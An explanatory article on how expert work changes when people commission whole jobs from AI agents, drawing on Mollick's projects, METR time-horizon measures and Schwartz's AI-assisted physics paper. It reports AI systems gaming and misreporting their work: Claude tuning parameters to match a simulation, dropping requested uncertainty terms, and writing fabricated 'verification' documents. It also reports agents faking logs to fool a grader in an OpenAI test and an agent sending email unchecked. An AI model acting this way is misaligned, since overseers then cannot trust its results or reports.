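# How expert work changes when a frontier AI model does the job and the expert commissions and judges it

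## What it means to commission work from an AI model

Commissioning work from an AI model means giving it a whole job in a written instruction, letting it choose the method, and judging the result. People have long commissioned work from architects, contractors and research assistants. Since late 2025 they have been able to do much the same with AI models, because the best ones can now work for hours on a single instruction. An expert who used to write the analysis or the program may now write a page of instructions and read the result. More then depends on how well the expert judges finished work, even though the expert has seen less of how it was done.

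A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the best-known ones. By itself, such a model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software lets it use tools, such as a code editor or a web search, and carry out many steps with little or no human input. A subagent is another agent that the first one starts to do part of the job or to check it. The brief is the written instruction for the job, which can be anything from one sentence to a long specification.

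In directing, the older way of working, the person goes step by step with the model, reading each answer and correcting its course. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes about AI at work, said in Sana's podcast interview *A case for friction, mentorship, and experimentation in the AI era* that chatbots needed close watching because they made many mistakes and could not act in the world, whereas users now assign long-running tasks. On his blog, One Useful Thing, he compares his new position to that of a patron. Directing and commissioning describe what the person does, and the same product often allows both. According to Harvard Business School guidance on Anthropic's model Claude, a user can watch and steer, or step away and come back to finished work.

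### One spreadsheet, updated twice

Suppose a finance manager has to update her company's cash forecast at the end of September. She has Claude inside Microsoft Excel, through an add-in that every paying subscriber could use by March 2026. If she directs the work, she asks which sheets need new figures, supplies them, and approves each change before asking for the next. If she commissions it, she writes one brief asking Claude to update the forecast with the third-quarter figures, extend it to the end of 2027, fix anything broken, and write a page for the board, and then she does something else. The table follows the job from start to finish, with invented but ordinary details.

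| Decision | When she directs | When she commissions |
|---|---|---|
| Which accounts to use | She pastes in the final September ledger | The agent finds two versions in the folder and takes one |
| Where a new cost belongs | The model suggests operating costs; she moves half to investment | The agent files it by its name |
| What to do about a missing figure | She rings the sales office | The agent carries August's figure forward |
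| How to calculate loan interest | She asks for the average balance | The agent keeps the formula it finds, or replaces it |
| Whether an odd formula is a mistake | She remembers why a colleague put it there | The agent "repairs" it |
| When to stop | She stops when the totals agree with her own | The agent stops when its tests pass |
| What the board needs to know | She drafts the caveats | The agent picks the changes worth a mention |

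The manager still sets the purpose, grants access to the files and accepts or rejects the result. The agent makes all seven decisions in the table, and some of them matter a good deal. One is how to calculate interest. Suppose a loan starts the year at £10 million, the company repays £2 million during the year, and the rate is 6%. Interest is £600,000 if calculated on the opening balance, but £540,000 if calculated on the average of the opening and closing balances, which is £9 million. The workbook balances either way, so testing its arithmetic won't catch the wrong choice. If the loan agreement prescribes one method, the agent has used the other and the manager signs off the forecast, the £60,000 difference is a hidden error, meaning a fault that remains after the person responsible has checked and accepted the work.

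She could ask the model that built the sheet to explain the figure, but she would then have to check the explanation too. When ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, tried the Claude add-in, the model worked backwards through a workbook to explain an interest charge on an existing loan. It also produced a worksheet of documentation. ICAEW found both useful, but warned that plausible statements in such documentation may be false and that accountants should be as sceptical of the text as of the formulas.

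### From brief to delivery

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the brief and writes a request to use a tool, in a format the surrounding software recognises. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead of another request.

A long job usually begins with a plan. The agent looks through the folder and turns the brief into a list of tasks, filling gaps in the brief as it does so. If the brief says "fix anything broken", the agent has to decide what counts as broken. It may then start subagents, such as one to collect exchange rates and another to go through old formulas. The main agent gives each subagent a short brief and gets back a short report, so it too doesn't see some of the choices made. For example, it receives an exchange rate without the three sources that the subagent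 compared.

Once the agent has the material, it uses its tools to open the workbook, write formulas and run small programs. It tests its work, for instance by recalculating every sheet and comparing the new forecast with the old. Some agents add an adversarial review, in which a separate agent is told to assume the work is wrong and find out how. If a test fails, the agent revises the work, often several times, and the file it delivers usually contains only the last version. It then summarises hours of work in a message that takes a minute or two to read.

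In practice these stages overlap. In One Useful Thing, Mollick went through the transcript of a session of several hours with Fable, a 2026 Anthropic model. The agent started other agents to do research, wrote code while they ran, then started more agents and tests to verify the code, and took notes on its progress throughout. When he asked for better data, it set up groups of agents that tested one another's results. This is one user's account of one session, but it includes every stage from plan to revision.

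### Why the choices go unseen

Process visibility is how well a person can see and understand the choices a model made to reach its result. Mollick complained that he was not shown Fable's decisions, that the process was too long to be worth following, and that the model made hundreds of small choices he did not understand. Solving one of these problems would not solve the others.

Sometimes the product doesn't show the model's choices. The vendor may display a progress bar, or a line for each step, and hide the details. A better interface would fix this, and Mollick acknowledges that he may be sidelined only temporarily for that reason, though he suspects that more capable models will leave people with less to do.

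A complete log creates a different problem for the finance manager. If it lists every cell changed and every search run, reading it could take longer than updating the forecast by hand. Mollick told Sana that even a fully reproducible chain of steps would not be enough, because people do not verify as much as they should. The manager can read a sample or have another agent search the log for unusual entries, but either way she has to supply some of the expert time and other resources needed to establish that the result is good enough to use.

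Lastly, the reader may lack the knowledge to follow the record. The agent might record in the log that it calculated interest on the opening balance, but if the manager has never read the loan agreement, that line means nothing to her, however prominently the screen displays it. She can only fix this by learning what she needs to know or asking a colleague who already knows it. I expect this to be hardest for people who commission work outside their own field, where commissioning is also most tempting.

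### How long a job a model can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, devised the best-known measure of task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time that humans typically take over tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR timed people with relevant expertise, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

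p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t the time a human needs, h the time horizon and b a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The hours are human hours and measure the size of the task; the model itself may take much less time, or more.

In March 2025 METR still judged that models could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. Agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with the skills needed for single steps. A small gain in accuracy per step can make a long job feasible. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects a mistake, completes a hundred steps without error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it does so 90% of the time.

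When Cotra, who works at METR, made her forecasts for the year in January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). She expected horizons to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast much too conservative. There was little to commission from models while they could manage only tasks of a few minutes, but a job of five or 12 hours is the kind a manager gives a colleague with a brief and collects the next day.

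### What the hours do not show

A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, and nobody who signs a cash forecast would accept that rate. If b in the formula is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks and reaches 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. I assumed this value of b, but for any realistic value, the jobs a person can hand over without worry are far shorter than the 50% horizon.

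Cotra gives the headline number for Opus 4.6 a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because the test contains few very long tasks. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two. Raising a system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

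*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's newest results. According to a second-hand account, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The models' judgement lagged behind their coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and much expert work can't be checked that way.

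Figures from real work are lower as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimated that in October agents inside the company independently completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI produced these figures about its own products. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

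In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, against four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's test. Part of that gap comes from how task length is measured. METR's hours are those of a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. The OpenAI number also includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. I would not rely on the exact minutes, but like OpenAI's figures, they indicate that success on a tidy test overstates success on messy work.

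### The jagged frontier

Length is only part of what makes a job hard for a model. A model may do one task well and another badly, even when the two look equally difficult to a person. This uneven boundary of AI ability is called the jagged frontier, a name that comes from a 2023 experiment by Mollick and several co-authors. The experiment is now out of date, since it tested consultants using the April 2023 version of GPT-4 in a chat window.

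*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. After each did a first task without AI, the researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it. About half the consultants (385) developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 small tasks, which the researchers had pretested to make sure GPT-4 could handle them. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. Human graders scored answers about 30% higher when consultants had GPT-4 alone and 34% higher when they also had the training.

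The other 373 consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to develop. They received a spreadsheet that seemed complete and notes from interviews with company insiders. The notes contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to get the answer wrong even when given all the material and the plain instructions. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% found the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and training. The trained group also spent the least time on the task.

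Graders who did not know the correct answer scored the recommendations for clarity, coherence and persuasiveness, and gave higher marks to consultants who had used GPT-4, including those who had picked the wrong brand. This is the study's most uncomfortable result for anyone who judges work by reading the finished product. It rests on a single task, which the researchers designed to lie outside the frontier, so the size of the loss is little guide to how often such tasks turn up in practice.

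The boundary has moved a long way since 2023. Mollick cites counting the letters in a word and olympiad mathematics as former weak spots that newer models have overcome. But the boundary is still uneven. In OpenAI's figures for 2026, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model, 35% at launching it, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. An outsider would struggle to guess that order. Mollick thinks people often need to know their own job well to learn where the boundary runs in it, and the finance manager can't find out from a published benchmark whether the loan interest falls within what the model can do.

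Any commissioned job raises four questions: what the expert asked for, what the expert could see of how the model did the work, how anyone checked the result, and who was responsible for it when other people relied on it.

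## A researcher commissions a map and a research tool

Claude Fable 5 was the first of Anthropic's "Mythos-class" models available to the public. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, Mollick (2026) describes what he commissioned from it during early access that June, including a map of travel times and a piece of research software. Some jobs ran for up to a dozen hours. He chose the tasks and judged the results himself, and he reports no independent audit of the map or the software. His account is good evidence of what an expert can and can't see when commissioning work, but weaker evidence of how often the work turns out well.

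### The travel-time map

An isochrone is a line joining all the places a traveller can reach from a starting point in the same time. The first isochrone map, made in 1881, showed travel times from London. Mollick had asked earlier models to build one, and none had come close to a useful result.

His brief was a few sentences long. He wanted a beautiful, fully researched map on which people could pick a city and see real travel-time lines that accounted for flights, journeys to and from airports, trains, driving and walking. The data did not have to be live, but it had to be real and come from research. A few cities were enough to start with, though wider coverage was better. The model suggested the style of the 1881 original, he agreed, and the model then worked on its own for several hours.

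Fable gave much of the research to subagents. They looked up more than 2,200 flights, rail schedules from the French TGV to the Japanese Shinkansen, and road speeds for each country from several academic papers. Mollick believes most of the subagents ran on Claude Sonnet, a cheaper model, but he isn't certain.

The brief mentioned travel to and from airports but not how long a traveller waits inside one. Suppose the agent allows 90 minutes where a more cautious planner would allow two hours. With the longer wait, everyone who flies has half an hour less to travel after landing, so at 80 km/h the eight-hour line moves 40 km closer to the arrival airport, though the map looks just as convincing.

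Mollick noticed that many remote places, such as Greenland, had estimated travel times, although he had asked for real data. He told Fable to find the actual times. This time it combined the research with an adversarial review. The agents worked out how often ships sail to Pitcairn Island in the Pacific and how to get from Ottawa to Grise Fiord in the Canadian Arctic.

The finished page lists its methods and sources, so a sceptical reader can look up a route. Mollick doesn't report doing this. He noticed the estimates for Greenland, but he probably would not have noticed a wrong connection between two well-served cities. Such an error hardly matters in a blog demonstration.

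### Concord

The research software is a more serious case. Mollick often studies messy human answers, such as ideas for new products. Researchers have people rate each answer, for example on how innovative it is, and then compare the ratings statistically to check whether they are reliable. Recent studies suggest that AI models could do the rating, but calibrating their judgement against people's has been difficult and expensive. Mollick asked Fable to solve the problem. It wrote a 19-page design document and then spent nine and a half hours implementing it. The software, which Fable named Concord, takes in several datasets, calibrates human and AI ratings against each other, and analyses the results.

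Small choices in such a tool can do a lot of damage later. Suppose two raters agree on 90 ideas out of 100, and each of them calls 90% of the ideas ordinary. Chance alone would produce agreement on 82% of the ideas, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The same ratings look excellent as raw agreement and mediocre after the correction, so whoever chooses which number the software reports makes a methodological decision for every study that uses the software.

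Mollick spent an hour checking the results of nine and a half hours of work. As an expert in this kind of research, he spotted errors and omissions and had Fable correct them. A review can reasonably take less time than the work itself, but its value depends on which faults it can reveal. Some of the faults he found came from the design he had asked for, so finding them took knowledge of what researchers need, and testing the program against its design document would not have exposed them. He was less able to judge the code, and expected that a software engineer would still find bugs that he could not find quickly. He published Concord for others to use or modify, with a warning that it was surely imperfect. Anyone who bases a study on it is therefore responsible for the checking he left undone.

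After one prompt and one piece of feedback, Fable also wrote what Mollick called the most sophisticated social science paper he had seen from an AI. He does not mention any check of it. According to a comment under the post, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro praised the paper's empirical setting but recommended major revision, mainly because it found several central concepts fragile and the strongest claims were not the ones the paper had registered. Researchers who preregister a study write down their hypotheses and analyses before they look at the data. Otherwise they can keep running tests until one gives a "significant" result. If they run 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold and no real effect exists, the chance of at least one such result is 64%.

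The commenter considered these complaints routine for peer review, but said they had not read the full paper. Journals often ask for major revisions, but the complaint about registration concerns the paper's most striking findings, and someone who has not read the whole paper cannot tell whether GPT-5.5 Pro missed a more serious problem.

### From collaborator to patron

Mollick's first book on AI, *Co-Intelligence*, treated the chatbot as an intern or co-worker whose mistakes a person corrects. *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence* (Mollick, 2026) places that advice in the era of chatbots. Mollick had begun to move away from it in September 2025, when his post *On Working with Wizards* compared the new systems to wizards and their users to an audience who ask for something, wait, and verify the result if they can. He based the comparison on tests with material he knew thoroughly.

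In one test, the researcher gave GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model for paying users, the first major paper of his academic career, which had taken him over a year to write and had passed peer review at a major journal. He told the model to criticise the paper's methods, find better ones and apply them. It returned a critique after nine minutes and 40 seconds, and had apparently run its own code, including Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with random inputs. The critique upheld the paper's main claim. It also identified a small error that nobody had noticed, in two sets of numbers that appeared in separate tables and whose connection the paper did not state.

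Mollick could confirm the error by looking at the two tables. The rest of the model's report was harder to confirm, because he did not know how the model had found the error or whether it had done everything it reported. Commissioned criticism is easiest to check when it finds a fault, because a reader who is told that the main claim holds up has to rely on tests they did not watch.

Mollick also gave Claude Opus 4.1 an old workbook from his entrepreneurship classes, a financial model of a small desk manufacturer, and asked for a version about a cheese shop that taught the same lesson. Claude read the lesson plan and formulas, chose its own steps, fixed the new workbook twice without being asked, and delivered it within minutes. Mollick found no substantive error, though he would have assumed fewer business days in the year. He called this a difference of opinion, which is fair for a classroom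 exercise. In a real shop's budget, however, each extra business day adds a day's sales, so the owner would want a say in how many to assume.

For a third test, he had Google's NotebookLM make a video about developments in AI since his book appeared, based on the book and about 140 of his posts. Because he had written the source material, he could check the video thoroughly, and he went through it several times, checking every fact. All the numbers were correct, and his one real complaint was that the video didn't mention his co-authors on the Boston Consulting Group study.

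By November 2025 he wrote, in a passage on Google's Gemini 3 quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), that the person in the loop had moved from fixing AI mistakes to directing AI work. He still thought the model needed a manager to guide and check it. In June 2026 he became a patron, who describes what he wants, pays for it and judges the result. He added that a patron commissions one artist, whereas Fable is more like a whole studio whose floor the client never visits.

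In 2025, the wizard in Mollick's metaphor was the model. In June 2026 he was no longer sure that he was the wizard himself, and in his new book, *Co-Existence*, the "conjurer" is the person who hands a whole task to an agent. The sociologist Carrigan (2026), in *The declining potential for agency with LLMs*, sees this sequence as a steady loss, with each generation of models leaving less for people to do. Mollick's own practice was less uniform. While he was commissioning software from Fable, he was finishing a book for which he wrote every draft himself, had several AI models check the facts, and still read every paper he cited. He reasoned that readers had paid for his views and that AI was a poor writer at that length anyway.

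### Judging the result

Mollick's advice in the wizard post follows from the tests. People should learn when to hand over a whole job and when to work with the model step by step, which he still thought often gave better results than the model alone. They should become good judges of output rather than process, using AI enough to develop an instinct for where it fails. And they should trust results provisionally, asking whether each is useful enough for its purpose, because complete verification was becoming impossible.

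Provisional trust suits the map and the cheese shop, where a mistake does little harm. It is harder to apply to Concord, because the person deciding whether the software is good enough doesn't know which studies will depend on it. Mollick points out that a wrong satnav route soon leads to a dead end, while a wrong analysis may give no sign of trouble. His advice also depends on experts being able to tell good output from bad by looking at it. The Boston Consulting Group experiment showed that graders who don't know the right answer can give good marks to a polished wrong one. A connoisseur therefore needs some independent knowledge of the answer, and loses a chance to acquire it each time a model does the job.

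Mollick later gave a partial answer to this problem. In an interview with Safian in *كيف تثق بالذكاء الاصطناعي من دون الاستسلام له؟*, he advised people to try a strong model in their own field first, since outside it they may not notice the model's weaknesses. This is sound advice for learning how a model fails, but one finished product can easily span several fields, and Mollick knew research methods far better than he knew Concord's code.

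### Do competence and opacity rise together?

In the wizard post, Mollick claimed that the better a model gets, the harder it is to know when it is wrong. Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose somebody checks 50 of the map's 2,200 flights at random. If 5% of the flights (110) are wrong, the sample has a better than 90% chance of containing at least one of them, and the customer sends the map back. If only 0.5% (11) are wrong, the chance falls to about 22%, and the customer probably accepts the map with its errors. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 11, the checker would have to look up about 520 flights.

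The second map is still far better than the first. But each remaining fault is more likely to become a hidden error, and a checker who keeps finding nothing has less and less reason to keep checking. Better models also take on longer jobs. The critique of Mollick's paper took under ten minutes in 2025, and Concord took nine and a half hours in 2026. These were different tasks on different products, so they don't establish a precise trend, but nobody could read both records with equal care in an afternoon.

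The claim is weaker if opacity means how little the product shows. Of the three tools he tried in September 2025, Claude gave a summary of its steps, GPT-5 Pro gave less, and NotebookLM gave almost nothing, even though its job, making a video from his own posts, was not the most demanding of the three.

A better counterexample appeared on the same blog a year later. In *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) had the newer Fable 5.1 reconstruct the Italian author Umberto Eco's Milan library in 3D. The model found no floor plan, so it worked from a dozen videos, photographs of the bookcases and two library catalogues, reading spines frame by frame. It placed about 5,000 identified books among 27,000 shelf slots, labelled every book "certain", "guess" or "unknown", and used fog to mark the bookcases that no camera had captured. The labels may be wrong, but they show anyone checking the reconstruction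 where to start.

In the same month he asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for an action-film trailer for his book. The agent wrote a script, built a rough version in Blender, a 3D modelling program he had not known it could use, and then operated a video generator through his browser. He gave minor creative feedback, made none of the production decisions, and did not know exactly how the agent was doing the work. Greater ability did not by itself make either job more transparent or more opaque. A customer can ask for a map or a library to show its sources and uncertainties, but a trailer has no obvious place for them.

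### Opacity as a design choice

One reader of the wizard post thought Mollick was describing a property of products, because an agent is a loop of tool calls and designers choose how much of it users see. The reader worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which in 2025 already showed the model's reasoning and tool calls as they happened, so the reader could interrupt when the agent made a mistake. Most often, the reader caught it failing to make a test pass, treating the failure as minor, and moving on to summarise what it had completed. The reader also built small applications that let users see the model's source material, actions and stated reasons.

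This is a strong answer where the product hides the choices. A user who can see the failed test can ask about it, and a vendor could display it. But the reader also claimed that the difficulty of verifying is directly proportional to deliberate opacity, which can't be right for long jobs. Even if the screen showed every search for every flight, the checker would still have to look up about 520 flights. Somebody who watches an agent for nine and a half hours, ready to interrupt, has gone back to directing and given up most of the time that commissioning saves.

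Showing more of the steps also doesn't help someone who lacks the knowledge to follow them. Mollick had already written that even if he could see every step, he would need expertise in several fields, from coding to entrepreneurship, to understand them.

Mollick's June 2026 concession about interfaces covered both better ways to see the work and better ways to steer it midway. Seeing more of the work would again help with hidden choices. Steering midway could also make a long process manageable, but only if something picks out the few moments that deserve a person's attention, and even then steering would not supply expertise the person lacks.

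An interface can also show too much. In a March 2026 post, Mollick argued that people often lack the right tools even when the AI is capable enough. According to 4o4 AI's *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces*, a summary of that post, he cited a study of financial professionals who used GPT-4o for a complex valuation. The model made them more productive, but it presented information in ways that overwhelmed them, which cancelled part of the gain. The group was small and GPT-4o is an old model. Still, a designer who tries to fix an interface that shows too little by putting the whole log on the screen may overwhelm users further.

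### What the record is worth

Mollick complained that nobody showed him the details of the model's decisions, even though he could read a transcript of the map session. A transcript lists the agent's searches, files and tests, and any reasons the model wrote down, but it may not include a reason for each of several hundred choices.

Some parts of a record are also more reliable than others. Tool results come from the surrounding software, so a log entry showing a failed test is good evidence that the test failed. The model writes the closing summary and may leave the failure out, as the reader with Claude Code found. The physicist Matthew Schwartz, whose case comes next, received false assurances from his model about its work. A person with time to read only one should choose the test results rather than the summary.

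Even a log is good evidence only if the agent can't change it. Mollick (2026), in *Agency and Agents*, describes a security test at OpenAI in July 2026 in which agents believed that a grader would inspect how they had reached their answers. Some tried to alter or fake their records to fool it, though the test checked only whether the answers were right. OpenAI had removed the safeguards that consumer products have, and some of the tasks were impossible, so the episode gives no reason to think that Fable doctored the transcript of a travel map. Developers can guard against such tampering by storing logs where the agent can't write to them.

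### Getting some of the choices back

The person who commissions a job can decide in advance which choices to make themselves. The News International's *Wharton professor explains why no career is truly AI-proof* reports that Mollick said on a podcast that prompting now resembles managing. The user specifies what to make, what a good result looks like, how to test it and what the agent should show partway through, such as five mock-ups to choose from. A brief like this would have let him see a sample of the map's data before the agent filled in Greenland with estimates.

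He worked similarly on a later Fable project, a generator of fantasy kingdoms with trade routes, wars, family trees and dragons. Mowshowitz's *AI #176 Part 1* quotes him as saying that he first worked out a plan with the model and then let it build. After the release he heard that the game ran badly on phones and told Fable, which fixed it. Planning first let him settle the big choices early, but he learned of the phone problem only after people had started playing. Relying on users to find problems works well for a game but poorly for a statistical tool, because its users may never see a sign that something is wrong.

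Other early users deliberately delegated these choices. The day after Anthropic released Fable, the editors of the newsletter Confluence asked it to review their first six months of 2026. The result appeared under the model's name in *The View from Halfway Through 2026* (Claude, 2026). The editors told it to approach the analysis, the design and anything else however it liked, and to divide the work among subagents as it saw fit. This made sense because they were testing the model, but no interface could have restored their influence over decisions they had declined to make.

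By the end of August, Mollick no longer treated a shrinking human role as an automatic result of better models. In *Agency and Agents* he calls full automation the easy option, and proposes what he and his research partner Lilach Mollick call the Twilight Factory. In it, agents do most of the work, and a separate "facilitator" agent decides when to involve people. The facilitator should ask for approval before an agent spends money, contacts outsiders or opens sensitive material. It should call in an expert where the model is weak, and seek out other people's ideas because models tend to produce similar ones. It should also leave some of the interesting decisions to people, partly because making those decisions develops their judgement.

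This is the only proposal that addresses all three reasons why choices go unseen. The facilitator would point out a hidden choice, spare the person from reading the rest of the log, and take the question to somebody who understands it. For the map, it might have asked whether estimates would be acceptable for Greenland before the agents used any. But it would have to recognise that the question was worth asking, and an agent that is wrongly confident in its answer has no reason to ask. Mollick reports no trial of the idea. He does mention a small experiment in which he asked two agents for help with a task, and one emailed a colleague of his without checking first because he had earlier given it permission to send email.

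## A physicist supervises a paper he did not write

Matthew Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard, hoped to commission a research paper from an AI model but ended up directing the work. In the last two weeks of December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 did a calculation in quantum field theory, his speciality, and wrote it up on his instructions. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), a guest post on Anthropic's website, describes how he checked the work. Few people were better placed to judge the paper, but he did not see at first that its central formula was wrong.

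### The edge at three-quarters

When an electron and a positron collide at high energy, they can turn into a spray of other particles. Physicists describe the shape of the spray with a number called the C-parameter, which is 0 for two jets flying apart in a straight line and 1 for an even spray in all directions. Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, predicts how often each value occurs. The exact calculation is too hard, so physicists use a series of approximations, each allowing for more particles than the last.

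The simplest useful approximation has three particles. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are their energies, each divided by half the total energy, the three numbers add up to 2 and

C = 6(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃) / (x₁x₂x₃)

C is largest, at 3/4, when the particles share the energy equally and each x is 2/3. This approximation therefore predicts many collisions just below 3/4 and none above it, but real collisions don't show such a sudden drop. The next approximation adds a fourth particle, which can raise C above 3/4, but its formula contains the squared logarithm of C − 3/4 and goes to infinity as C approaches 3/4. Physicists correct this with resummation, adding up the most troublesome terms from every approximation at once to get a smooth curve. They call the feature at 3/4 a Sudakov shoulder.

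Schwartz and two colleagues had already worked out a method for the shoulders of two similar measures. *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026) extends that method to the C-parameter. He chose the problem because it resembled the projects he gives second-year doctoral students, with an established method and a clear end point. He was confident he could do it himself, so he could check every step.

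### Text prompts only

He began with a brief of about two sentences asking for the whole paper, including the derivation, a comparison with simulated collisions and a final plot with uncertainty bands. Every frontier model he tried failed. He then coached Claude by typing instructions into Claude Code. He did not let himself edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he allowed himself to paste in calculations by GPT and Gemini if he had obtained them through text prompts too.

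Claude, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each drafted a plan. Claude then merged the best parts and split the job into 102 tasks in seven stages. It wrote up each task in a separate file, with a summary for each stage, so that it could look up earlier results instead of keeping them all in context. It still cut corners, announcing in the first stage that it was ready to move on after seven of the 14 tasks.

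The paper went through more than 110 drafts in two weeks. Schwartz estimates that it would have taken him one to two years with a second-year student, or three to five months alone. Working alone is the fairer comparison, because a student also spends part of that time learning the subject. It gives a speed-up of six to 11 times, close to the "tenfold" he claims. Both estimates are his own guesses, because nobody did the same work without the model.

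### From a finished draft to a correct one

By the end of the third day, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft looked professional, and its calculated curves agreed with the simulation. Then Schwartz read it carefully and told Claude to compare the draft with its own notes, and Claude found a formula that didn't match. When he questioned a term containing the logarithm of 3, Claude replied that it had only been masking the problem. Agreement with a simulation is normally good evidence that a calculation is right, but Claude had adjusted parameters until the plots agreed instead of looking for the mistake.

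After two more days of corrections, Claude found nothing else wrong and produced a good-looking plot with an uncertainty band. The band shows how far the prediction moves when physicists vary certain arbitrary scales in the calculation. Schwartz had asked for the standard variations in three parts of the problem: the initial collision, the jets, and the low-energy or "soft" radiation around them. Claude left out the first set because it judged the variations too large, and it reshaped the curve to make it smoother. Leaving out a source of uncertainty makes a theory look more precise than it is, and nobody could have spotted the omission from the plot alone. Schwartz realised that he would have to check every step himself.

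The worst error was in the factorisation formula, the starting point for everything else in the paper. Such a formula splits a prediction into pieces that physicists can calculate separately, here one for the initial collision, one for each of three jets and one for the soft radiation. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it, and the result looked so natural that Schwartz missed the error at first. It took him hours to confirm that this was the problem. He then told Claude, in two sentences, that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it had to derive a new jet function from first principles. Claude did so and recalculated what depended on it.

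He then had Claude run the checks that specialists routinely make. For example, the final prediction must not depend on a scale the physicist chose arbitrarily, and it must reproduce the known approximations when expanded term by term. Claude did not know which checks to run, but with a brief instruction it could do each one in about five minutes, while a student might need two weeks. Every check exposed mistakes in the equations or the code.

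Claude's reports of checking were much less reliable. Asked to confirm that its formulas expanded correctly, it kept producing "verification" documents with coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper, and justified these by citing a consistency condition instead of calculating them. Elsewhere it replaced a complicated formula in the code with a simple product that gave the expected answer whenever one factor equalled one. That agreement wasn't evidence for the rest of the formula, because it would have occurred whatever the physics.

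In response, Schwartz gave Claude a standing instruction not to skip steps with phrases such as "this becomes", and to either show the calculation or admit that it didn't know. He also found that Claude tended to stop looking after one error, so he kept asking it to check until it found nothing new. This catches more mistakes, but he also says that under prolonged pressure Claude would give him the answer he seemed to want. A report of no further errors could therefore mean either that none were left or that Claude had stopped looking.

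Small mistakes survived all this. To find the largest value of C for three particles, the version dated 7 January 2026 maximises only the top of the fraction given above, although the bottom also varies. It then places the particles in the xz-plane but lists momenta in the yz-plane. The answer of 3/4 is correct and the later formulas use the right directions, so neither mistake affects the results. Both are still hidden errors, and the first is the kind of skipped step that the standing instruction was meant to prevent.

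### When three models agree

Schwartz had Claude write out every calculation in far more detail than the paper needed, and gave the result to GPT and Gemini before going through it himself. The extra detail gave the other models more steps to check. The models caught errors in one another's work. GPT also solved the hardest integral, in the soft-radiation part of the calculation, where Claude had asserted a relation without deriving it.

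Suppose each of the three models misses one error in five, and their misses are independent. Only 0.8% of errors would then get past all three. But if one error in ten is of a kind that none of them can detect, about 10.7% would get past all three, and a fourth similar model would hardly help.

Schwartz found terms that all three models had missed. Calculations in quantum field theory produce infinities, which physicists remove by a standard convention, MS-bar, that also removes certain constants. None of the models seemed able to apply it correctly, and they could not sort out a stray log(4π), a constant of about 2.5. The models probably share mistakes because they have learned from much the same papers and textbooks. Schwartz treated their agreement as a good sign but still read the calculations.

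### What he handed over and what he kept

Claude did the algebra, ran the simulations, wrote the code, made the figures and drafted the text. Schwartz chose the problem, knew which checks a correct answer must pass, and decided when to accept the paper. He also did a lot of minor work, such as telling Claude to move a label up a little.

Schwartz wanted to name Claude as a co-author. The preprint server arXiv does not allow AI authors, on the grounds that a language model cannot take responsibility, and he thought this a good point. The title page lists him as the only author, with Claude underneath as "AI research assistant". In the acknowledgements he says that he validated the calculations and is "fully responsible for the scientific content and integrity of this paper". He compares this with ordinary practice in physics, where students sign papers they may not fully understand and everyone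 blames the professor if something is wrong.

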